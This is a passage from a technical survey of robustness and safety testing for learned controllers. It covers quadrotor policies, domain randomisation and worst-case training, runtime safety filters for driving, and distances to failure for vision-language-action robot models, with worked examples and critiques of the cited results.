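where a larger τ means a slower motor, and they also limited the motors' strength. Each score is an average over 1,000 flights:

| Physics in training | Physics in the test | Learned policy | Geometric controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| nominal | nominal | 14.2 | 13.4 |
| nominal | 20% range | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| 20% range | 20% range | 13.6 | 12.2 |
| 40% range | 20% range | 13.5 | 11.8 |
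| instant motors | realistic motors | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| realistic motors | realistic motors | 13.1 | 12.6 |

The policy lost less accuracy than the geometric controller when the mass, inertia and thrust changed, but its accuracy fell sharply when the motors changed. With realistic motors, its average position error was 0.86 metres, compared with 0.23 for the geometric controller. Kunapuli and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The policy trained with instant motors, so it probably learned to jump between extreme commands that slower motors can't follow.

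These scores are rewards, so they don't give a radius, and a lower reward doesn't necessarily mean a safety violation. But they suggest that the ranking of the two controllers depends on which parameters are on the list. The policy may well be the more robust of the two if the list includes mass, inertia and thrust, but its radius could be far smaller if the list includes τ with a nominal value of zero.

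Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, a set of simulated tasks for comparing controllers from both fields, found the opposite ranking when they changed a physical constant, the length of the pole in cart-pole. The LQR controller, and a version of MPC that corrects its own model from data, seemed less affected than a policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their explanation is that even an inexact model of the physics helps a controller cope with similar machines. This experiment measured how well each controller stabilised the pole. Another experiment counted constraint violations, but it varied the amount of training data instead of the pole's length.

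In *A Few Lessons Learned in Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring safety by using a form of signal temporal logic (STL) to judge how quickly and accurately a simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter, reaches its commanded rotation rates. They cut one motor's maximum power to as little as 80 percent of normal and, in other tests, added gusts of wind. For comparison they used the Crazyflie's own PID controller and a much more reactive one they designed. The Crazyflie's own controller responds slowly, probably to protect its control of altitude, so outperforming it alone would show little.

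Bernini and colleagues conclude that policies trained only on a healthy quadcopter in still air have some built-in robustness to faults and wind. They compared more than 16,000 combinations of training settings, so unequal tuning may have affected this comparison too, this time in favour of the learned controllers.

*Designing a Robust Low-Level Agnostic Controller for a Quadrotor* (2022) addressed this by tuning its PID controllers with CMA-ES over the same range of quadrotor parameters used to train the policy. It reports that a learned controller can still do better when the vehicle's dynamics change mid-flight, leaving no chance to retune the PID gains.

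An engineer can also keep the PID controller and let a network add a correction to its commands. *Improving Wind Resistance Performance of Cascaded PID Controlled Quadcopters* (2023) tested this combination with a changed mass and then with a changed lift coefficient of the propellers. The quadcopter strayed 40 to 60 percent less from its target position than with the PID controller alone. The improvement was about 50 percent with unchanged parameters, so the network made the quadcopter steadier with or without the parameter changes. These figures don't show that it can tolerate a larger change before failing. The tests also changed only one parameter at a time, which can miss failures that occur only when both change.

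### Training on varied physics

The usual way to make a policy less dependent on its simulator is domain randomisation. At the start of each training run, the simulator draws new constants δ from a chosen distribution D, and the algorithm maximises the average return over all of them:

maximise over π: E over δ from D of [ expected return of π at δ ].

In the quadrotor experiment by Kunapuli and colleagues, the learned policy's reward fell by 0.85 when the physics varied, and training on the same variation recovered 0.21, about a quarter of the loss. The corresponding improvement for the geometric controller was 0.16, small enough to be chance. That controller has only eight gains to adjust, so it has little room to compensate.

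The randomised controllers were tested only on varied physics, so it is unknown how much randomisation worsens performance at the nominal point. The controllers trained with 40 percent variation show the effect of preparing for more variation than occurs. The geometric controller's average position error was 0.216 metres, a third higher than the 0.161 metres with 20 percent training. The policy's performance hardly worsened, and its position error fell slightly.

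Other results are mixed. Yuan and colleagues found that randomising the pole's length during training made their PPO policy more robust to changes in that length. Bernini and colleagues included motor faults and gusts in training, and also gave the network the faulty motor's remaining power or the wind's maximum strength and direction as extra inputs. They report no improvement so far over policies trained on nominal conditions. The nominal policies may already have handled these faults about as well as the hardware allows, since a quadcopter with a weak motor has to limit the other three to keep its balance.

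Because domain randomisation maximises average performance, it can produce a controller that is unsafe on rare machines. Suppose that, for the scalar plant from earlier, 99 machines in 100 have an actuator gain of 1 and one has a gain of 1.85, and that training can choose any controller u = −kx. Setting k = 1 minimises the average worst-case error. The ordinary machines then have errors of at most 0.1, but the error on the strong one can approach 0.67, well over the limit of 0.5. Lowering k would protect that machine, but it would raise the average because the total increase in error across the other 99 would exceed the reduction on the strong one.

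### Training against the worst case

Robust reinforcement learning replaces the average with a minimum over a set U of possible machines:

maximise over π: min over δ in U of [ expected return of π at δ ].

Applying this rule to the largest errors in the same example gives k = 0.70, which keeps the error below about 0.14 on both kinds of machine but raises the largest error on the ordinary machines by 43 percent.

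The robustness radius around the nominal gain of 1 also shrinks, from 0.80 to about 0.71. The new controller is safe for gains from 0.29 to 2.57, a wider range than the old one's 0.2 to 1.8, but the range has shifted towards stronger actuators, so its lower end is closer to 1. Worst-case training enlarges the radius only if U extends in the direction of the nearest failure. In this plant, training with a set U that extends equally far above and below the nominal gain gives k = 1 again, which has the largest possible radius.

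Finding the worst member of U for a neural policy is hard, so a common substitute is to train a second network, the adversary, to disturb the policy while the policy learns to resist. Yuan and colleagues tested one such method, RAP, in which the adversary disturbed the commands sent to the cart. The resulting policy withstood random noise on the commands but was less robust to a changed pole length. As with the CarCircle policy trained on perturbed observations, protection against one kind of disturbance did not carry over to changes in the physics.

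When a system's equations are known, the effect of worst-case training can be verified. Junnarkar and colleagues' adversarial training, described earlier, enlarged the pendulum's certified area by 35 percent. Methods that design a controller for maximal resilience also need these equations.

### Retraining on the violations found

Zhang and colleagues suggest using the violations found while searching for the nearest one to redesign or retrain the controller, but neither of their studies reports an experiment on this. The scalar plant shows what could go wrong with this approach.

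Start with u = −0.5x, whose radius is 0.6, and suppose a search finds the violation at a gain of 0.39. Retraining then picks the k that minimises the largest error over the nominal gain and every violating gain found so far. A new search looks for the nearest violation of the new controller, and the cycle repeats:

| Round | k | Safe gains | Radius | Next violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.50 | 0.40 to 3.60 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
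| 1 | 1.44 | 0.14 to 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.17 to 1.49 | 0.49 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.19 to 1.69 | 0.69 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.21 to 1.88 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

The first round of retraining repairs the violation at 0.39 and reduces the nominal machine's largest error from 0.20 to 0.18. But it cuts the radius by more than half, because the controller now responds so strongly that an actuator 26 percent stronger than nominal causes a violation. Nothing in the training data indicated this risk, and testing only the repaired setting would not reveal it. It takes three more rounds to bring the radius close to its maximum of 0.8.

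Each round requires a complete new search. The 2024 study used 10,000 simulations per search, so five searches would take 50,000, not counting training. A network can also change in many more ways than a single number k, so a repair could create a new unsafe area anywhere in the parameter space. Keeping the nominal point and all earlier violations in the training set, as in this example, helps preserve old repairs but does not guard against new failures.

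### Monitoring the parameters in operation

If the radius can't be made large enough, the machine can watch for a drift towards the boundary and slow down, stop or switch controllers in time. Zhang and colleagues propose this as another use for the violations. The monitor has to estimate the parameters from the machine's behaviour. In the scalar plant, every step satisfies x(t+1) − x(t) = g·u(t) + w(t), so a least-squares estimate of the gain is

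ĝ = Σ u(t)·[x(t+1) − x(t)] / Σ u(t)².

A good controller makes the gain hard to estimate because it keeps the error small, so it sends only small commands, which provide little information about the gain. If the disturbance is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 and the controller is u = −0.5x, the standard error of ĝ at the nominal gain is about 1.73/√n after n steps, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 300 steps. That is fast enough for a battery that drains over hours, but too slow if the gain suddenly drops to 0.3, because the error can then exceed its limit in nine steps.

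The alarm also needs a threshold. The distance at which a search finds a violation is only an upper bound on the radius, so an alarm set just below it may come too late. A certified distance is a safer threshold where one exists.

A policy that keeps learning during operation might adapt to a change in its environment, in which case a monitor should step in only when the change is too fast or too large. Tomashevskiy builds such a monitor for driving. One network summarises recent traffic as a vector, and another forecasts that vector ten updates ahead. The distance A between the current and forecast vectors measures the coming change. The capacity C is a chosen quantile of the changes in the training data after which violations fell below a target rate within a set time. If A exceeds C, the monitor lowers its risk threshold and replaces actions whose risk exceeds it.

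A weakness of the rule for C is that it counts only successful recoveries. Suppose the policy recovers from all of 100 small changes and from 20 of 100 large ones. The 90th percentile of these 120 recoveries is a large change, so the monitor would classify large changes as manageable, even though the policy fails to recover from four out of five of them. A lower quantile makes this error less likely but still leaves the failures out of the calculation.

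Tomashevskiy tested the signal as a penalty during learning, as a filter on actions, and as both together. The figures are percentages of time steps with a violation, averaged over ten seeds:

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000-step window | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Penalty | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Filter | 5.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
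| Both | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The filter roughly halved the violations in two of the three columns. It did worse than the combined version in the first column, but the difference is within the confidence intervals. However, the traffic had a 50 percent chance of switching at every step, so the first 1,000 steps after a switch contain about 500 more switches. This is why the unprotected policy's rates of 6.9 and 7.0 are almost equal. The experiment measures safety in constantly changing traffic and provides little evidence about recovery from a single change. The study also does not fully analyse how well the protected cars drive, so the loss in performance is unknown.

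A simpler filter does without learned forecasts. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives each run a total budget of risk and limits the risk of every action to

(remaining budget / remaining steps) × g,

where g is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls when traffic is dense or changing. He describes the limit as tightening while the budget runs down. The arithmetic doesn't bear this out. An action that uses at most its share leaves at least the same share for every later step, so with a constant g the limit can only stay the same or grow. A budget of 10 over 100 steps allows 0.1 per step at first, and if the first 50 steps use only 2, the rest may use 0.16 each. Any tightening has to come from g, or from steps at which no acceptable action was available.

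The filter still reduced the average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 percent, without retraining the policy, across four simulated driving tasks, each with steady traffic and three degrees of change. The largest reduction was on a racetrack, from 8.6 to 0.3 percent, and the smallest was at an intersection, from 4.5 to 0.7 percent. The average minimum distance between cars fell in all four tasks (from 25.4 to 19.8 in the merging task, for example), so the filter did not reduce collisions by keeping cars farther apart.

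Neither filter has a proven radius. Tomashevskiy's guarantee that every action stays within its limit holds if an acceptable alternative always exists and the filter's risk estimate is correct. His experiments changed the traffic around the car but not the car itself. If the brakes lost 40 percent of their strength, the filter could approve an action after wrongly predicting that the car would stop in time, because both the filter and the policy would still be based on the brakes' original strength.

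## Robot policies that act on images and instructions

The controllers in the earlier examples receive a short list of numbers, such as positions and speeds. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, receives camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the milk", and its output moves a robot arm. Anything the camera shows can affect its behaviour, so the environment has very many parameters, with no common unit.

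### From an image to a movement

*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. One encoder turns the camera image into tokens, which are short lists of numbers, and another does the same for the instruction. A transformer, the kind of network used in chatbots, predicts action tokens from both sets. A final layer converts these into seven numbers: three for the movement of the robot's hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The robot moves, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats until the robot finishes or runs out of time.

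These policies learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations. Many studies test OpenVLA, an open model with 7.6 billion weights. It combines a language model with two image encoders, and its developers trained the combined model further on demonstrations from many types of robot.

In the notation of the control loop, the policy now computes

aₜ = π(oₜ, ℓ), with oₜ = C^δ(sₜ),

where ℓ is the instruction and C^δ is the camera's view of the state. A heavier cup changes the transition function T^δ, a cup in a new place changes the starting states I^δ, and a tilted camera or a brighter lamp changes C^δ. All of these can be environment parameters, because each stays constant through a run.

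### Distance between scenes

Even a single parameter can lack an obvious scale for measuring changes. Wang and colleagues took simulated runs that had succeeded under normal light and repeated them with the scene's brightness multiplied by factors between 1/20 and 20. About 60 percent still succeeded at 0.15 times normal brightness, and about 40 percent did above eight times normal. These changes are similar in size as ratios, so brightening seems more harmful. But dimming to 0.15 subtracts only 0.85 times normal brightness, and about 70 percent of runs still succeeded when that amount was added. Dimming therefore seems more harmful when changes are measured as differences.

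Combining several parameters into one distance is harder still, because no measurement can determine how many centimetres of movement are equivalent to replacing a carrot with a sponge. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) uses the Euclidean distance between lists of numbers that describe each scene's objects, positions and orientations. If the seven objects in its tests were numbered 1 to 7 and positions were in metres, replacing an object with the next one would count as a distance of 1, but moving it between opposite corners of the work area would count as only 0.6.

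Benchmarks for vision-language-action models (VLAs) mostly do not measure different types of environmental change on a common scale. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) ranks changes by severity within each type, such as blur, but does not treat equal ranks as physically equivalent across types. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) tests 268 settings of 33 attributes, one attribute at a time, and expresses each result relative to the policy's performance in the unchanged scene. This makes the effects on performance comparable across attributes, but not the sizes of the changes.

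### Random changes to the scene

*VLATest* generates scenes by randomly varying the objects, their positions and orientations, the lighting and the camera. Wang and colleagues produced 18,604 scenes for four tasks and tested seven models released between 2022 and 2024. Even with normal lighting and an unmoved camera, the models on average picked up the right object in only 12.8 percent of scenes and put one object into another in only 0.5 percent. In a separate test, adding four unrelated objects reduced the success rate for picking up an object from 17.3 to 8.3 percent.

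Wang and colleagues repeated the scene from each of the 1,434 successful runs three times, with random changes to the camera or lighting. When the camera was moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 5 degrees about each axis, 34.0 percent of the repeats succeeded. With changed lighting, 61.3 percent succeeded.

These figures may overstate the effect of the changes, because a scene enters the sample only if the policy first succeeds at it. A policy that completes a scene half the time would also fail half of any identical repeats. Success fell even when the light dimmed by less than 10 percent, which looks more like this kind of chance failure than an effect of lighting. With changed lighting, OpenVLA lost about two thirds of its successes at picking up objects but none in 474 repeats of the other three tasks, perhaps because the lighting change did not take effect there.

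### Two memorised positions

In *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed only the position of the item, such as a milk carton, that the robot had to pick up and drop in a bin. They tested a version of OpenVLA that its developers had fine-tuned for the object tasks in LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. They placed the item at each of LIBERO's six standard positions, with and without five other objects, and at four new positions without the other objects. They ran ten trials of each task at each position.

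OpenVLA succeeded only at the two positions where targets had stood during training, and in at most half of the trials there. The arm went straight to one of these positions, apparently at random, whether or not the target was there. Choosing between the two with equal odds would explain both the 50 percent limit and the complete failure elsewhere.

The tolerance region here consists of separate pieces. If the published coordinates are in metres, the two training positions are about 22 centimetres apart, and the nearest failing position is about 7 centimetres from one of them, centre to centre. A tester who moved the target from one training position to the other would see successes again, although positions much closer to the start fail.

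The 50 percent limit conflicts with a result in *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), where a fine-tuned OpenVLA failed in only 11.6 percent of runs on LIBERO's object tasks under standard conditions. Pang and colleagues switched off the saved starting scenes that LIBERO normally loads, which slightly shifted the objects, the bin and the robot's hand. If this small shift caused the difference, OpenVLA is sensitive to the starting pose as well as to large displacements.

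A policy that fails to reach a moved object may still be able to do so. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) finds that an instruction can trigger a reach to an object's usual position even when the network's attention has located the object in its new place. Strengthening the influence of visual information, without changing the network's weights, raised the success rate with moved objects from 16.6 to 40.8 percent.

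### A radius in centimetres

One physical quantity at a time does have a clear scale. An engineer can choose a reference scene, move the cup in a direction u while keeping everything else fixed, and measure the failure probability p at each distance s. With an acceptable failure probability ε, as in the probabilistic radius, the distance to failure in that direction is

r_ε(u) = inf { s : p(δ₀ + s·u) > ε }.

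The smallest value over all directions is the radius for the cup's position. Adding another parameter, such as the lighting, may shrink it.

Recording the first failed run is simpler than estimating p, but it gives misleading results for a policy that sometimes fails even in the standard setup. π0.5, a newer VLA, failed in 4 percent of standard runs in the tests by Liu and colleagues. With ten runs at each distance, a third of the distances would show at least one failure even if moving the cup had no effect. On average, the first failure would come at the third distance tested, whatever the spacing. Estimating p takes more runs, and with 100 per distance the standard error is at most 5 percentage points. At the 20 seconds per run that Wang and colleagues report, testing one direction from 0 to 24 centimetres in 1-centimetre steps would take about 14 hours.

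*WorldFailBench* (2026) gives examples of such boundaries in simulated tasks, changing one property of the scene while keeping the task and the policy fixed:

| Property changed | Every run succeeded | Every run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cup's position along one axis | +20 cm | +24 cm |
| Tray's rotation | −60° | −80° |
| Roller's size, relative to the original | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The robustness radius for the cup's position is therefore at most 24 centimetres for any acceptable failure probability below 100 percent. It could be much smaller, because the cup moved in only one direction. The policy also went from complete success to complete failure within 4 centimetres.

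The engineer also needs to choose the reference scene carefully, because a policy that learned from demonstrations of many scenes has no single nominal point. The engineer can choose one typical scene, or measure the distance to the nearest scene in the training data. For OpenVLA in LIBERO, the second option would mean measuring the distance to the nearer of the two memorised positions.

A large radius can also mean that a policy doesn't use the quantity being changed. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) adds errors of known physical size to the robot's measurement of its own hand position. For one policy on one group of tasks, errors below 5 millimetres had no visible effect, while errors of 2 centimetres halved the success rate. Two other models, NORA and MolmoAct, scored exactly the same with errors of 5 centimetres as with none, because their software never passes this measurement to the network.

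### Searching for failing scenes

Random tests can miss the worst conditions, so Liu and colleagues searched for them with CMA-ES. One search varied the three rotation angles of an object, and another varied the position, spread and brightness of a lamp. Their score rewards task failure heavily and also rewards actions that differ in direction from those in the standard scene, much like the trajectory heuristic of Zhang and colleagues. The table gives failure rates in percent, averaged over four groups of LIBERO tasks:

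| Policy | Standard scene | Random rotation | Worst rotation found | Random lighting | Worst lighting found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 56 | 83 | 38 | 63 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42 | 68 | 26 | 48 |
| UniVLA | 7.3 | 49.5 | 88 | 12.5 | 34.5 |
| π0.5 | 4.0 | 35 | 86 | 5 | 12 |

π0.5 is hardly affected by lighting but fails about as often as the other policies under the worst rotations. These rotations include objects lying on their side or upside down, which may be hard for any gripper to pick up, so part of the failure rate may reflect the task rather than the policy. The search looks for the worst rotation at any distance, so the results don't give a radius. A rotation of 20 degrees might already cause failure, or it might take 120.

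Retraining π0.5 on the scenes found reduced its failure rate from 85.8 to 56.8 percent under the worst rotations and from 12.3 to 6.3 percent under the worst lighting. Its failure rate in standard scenes rose only from 4 to 5 percent.

Kanwal and colleagues look for many different failures instead of the worst one. After each simulated run, their program retrains a small model that predicts the probability of failure from the scene's description. One version of the program gives each candidate scene the score

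α·p_fail + (1 − α)·d,

where d is the distance to the nearest scene already tested, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The weight α grows from near 0 to 0.85 during the search. Suppose that candidate A has a predicted failure probability of 0.9 and a distance of 0.2, while B has 0.5 and 0.9. When α is 0.1, B wins by 0.86 to 0.27. When α is 0.8, A wins by 0.76 to 0.58. The search therefore explores first and concentrates on likely failures later.

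They tested four VLAs on a single task, picking up one of seven objects, with ten searches of 200 scenes each:

| Policy | Failures in random scenes | Failures in the best guided search |
|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 97.5% |

Spreading the tests out by distance alone found hardly more failures than random testing, so the gain comes from the prediction model. GR00T-N1.6 failed in 65.3 percent of the scenes the search chose, which measures how well the search finds failures. It failed in 35.6 percent of scenes drawn at random from that work area, which estimates how often the policy fails there. Kanwal and colleagues describe this difference as a drop in success rate from 64.4 to 34.7 percent, but only the choice of scenes changed, not the policy. Neither figure gives a distance, because the search has no reference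 scene. If it had one, the same prediction model could help find the nearest failure.

### Distances in a learned embedding

Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, avoid choosing units by letting a network learn the distance. The network turns an image of the scene and a short description into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. Its training data are runs of the robot policy, each with a label for success or failure. For two runs whose embeddings are a distance d apart, part of the training loss is

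- d, if both runs succeeded or both failed;
- max(0, m − d), if one succeeded and the other failed.

The first rule pulls runs with the same outcome together, and the second pushes runs with different outcomes at least m apart. A reinforcement learning agent then searches the embedding for failures without running the robot, assigning each point the outcome of the nearest known run. This produces a map of likely failures, which can also be used to rank scenes that were not in the training data.

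The map seems useful for choosing what to repair. When Sagar and colleagues gave the agent pairs of one success and one failure, it ranked the failure as riskier in about 81 percent of cases, averaged over three tasks. Fine-tuning one lifting policy on the failures the agent ranked highest raised its accuracy from 67.9 to 92.8 percent. Fine-tuning on all known failures used about seven times as much data and reached 85.5 percent. An average over known variations cannot rule out new failures elsewhere, like those that retraining caused in the scalar plant.

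Distances in this embedding are not physical distances. Suppose a robot can grasp a cup displaced by up to 20 centimetres. The training loss pushes apart the embeddings of scenes at 19.9 and 20.1 centimetres, because the robot succeeds in one and fails in the other, and pulls together those of scenes at 21 and 40 centimetres, because it fails in both. If training fitted the data perfectly, all successes would lie at one point and all failures at least m away, where m is a number the developers chose. The "radius" in the embedding would then be at least m whether the physical radius was 2 centimetres or 20.

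An experiment with red light shows a milder form of this effect. As the light dimmed over five steps, the embedding's distance from the brightest scene grew from 0 to 0.22, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.67. The distances are in the right order, but the largest jump came between the second and third scenes, where the robot went from failing to succeeding. Sagar and colleagues also note that some points in the embedding correspond to no physically possible scene, so the nearest failing point may be a failure that could never happen. Engineers can use the embedding to choose which scenes to test, but they still have to measure the change in centimetres, degrees or units of light.

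### Newer policies

Results from 2026 show higher success rates but large differences between types of change. *LIBERO-Plus* extends LIBERO with seven kinds of change, including camera viewpoint, lighting, object layout and the robot's starting pose. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six recent models under six kinds of change. The system it calls OpenPI succeeded in 85.3 percent of the changed scenes on average, GR00T-N1.7 in 75.1 percent and FastWAM in 70.7 percent. OpenPI scored below several of the others in unchanged scenes, so success there is a poor guide to robustness.

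Camera and robot changes were the hardest, with average success rates of 58 and 60 percent. The type of change that lowers success most differs between policies. Xiaomi-Robotics-0's success rate fell to 40 percent under camera changes, while GR00T-N1.7's fell to 38 percent under changes to the robot. An average over all types of change can hide a weakness to one of them. A model from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeded in 88.1 percent of runs with sensor noise, the best result in its comparison, but in only 9.8 percent with a moved camera.

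### Task failure and safety violation

A robot that misses a cup has failed its task but may not have harmed anything. In signal temporal logic, the task is usually an "eventually" formula and a safety limit an "always" formula, for example

φ_task = ◇(milk in the bin) and φ_safe = □(contact force < F).

The formulas for task success and for the force limit each have their own radius, and either radius can be the smaller one. An arm that never moves stays within the force limit but fails every task. If an arm knocks over a glass and then delivers the milk, it can complete its task despite exceeding the force limit.

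Wang, Liu, Pang, Kanwal, Sagar and their colleagues all measured task failure. Liu and colleagues saw jerky, oscillating movements in a real robot arm and described them as a danger to people, but the failure rates they reported don't measure this danger.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) records both outcomes. Its figures for OpenVLA-OFT work out as follows, in percent of all runs:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
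|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 42 | 6 |
| Task failed | 37 | 15 |

Only 21 percent of runs were unsafe, but counting every task failure as unsafe would put the unsafe rate at 52 percent. It would also miss the 6 percent of runs that completed the task unsafely.

Better policies also often complete tasks unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks recorded trajectories against safety conditions written in signal temporal logic, such as limits on contact and on disturbing nearby objects. Fifteen policies completed more than 90 percent of their tabletop tasks, but 18 to 28 percent of their runs were unsafe. In kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 percent of successful runs broke at least one condition. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) found that robots navigating by written instructions touched obstacles in 38.5 to 56.8 percent of successful runs when the simulator let them slide along the obstacles. When obstacles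 blocked the robots instead, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, so part of the original success depended on unrealistic sliding.

Preventing collisions can help a robot complete its task, since a collision can knock over objects it needs. *VLSA* (2025) adds a layer that changes the policy's actions as little as possible while keeping the arm clear of obstacles, and reports fewer collisions and more completed tasks.

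*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) examines safety in changed scenes, so it comes closest to the subject of a safety radius. The policy coped with small local changes, but changing the whole layout reduced its safety more than its ability to complete tasks. A test that moved objects progressively farther and recorded only task success would therefore overestimate the safety radius. Applying the conditions from *SafeVLA-Bench* to every run would locate the safety boundary as well as the success boundary.
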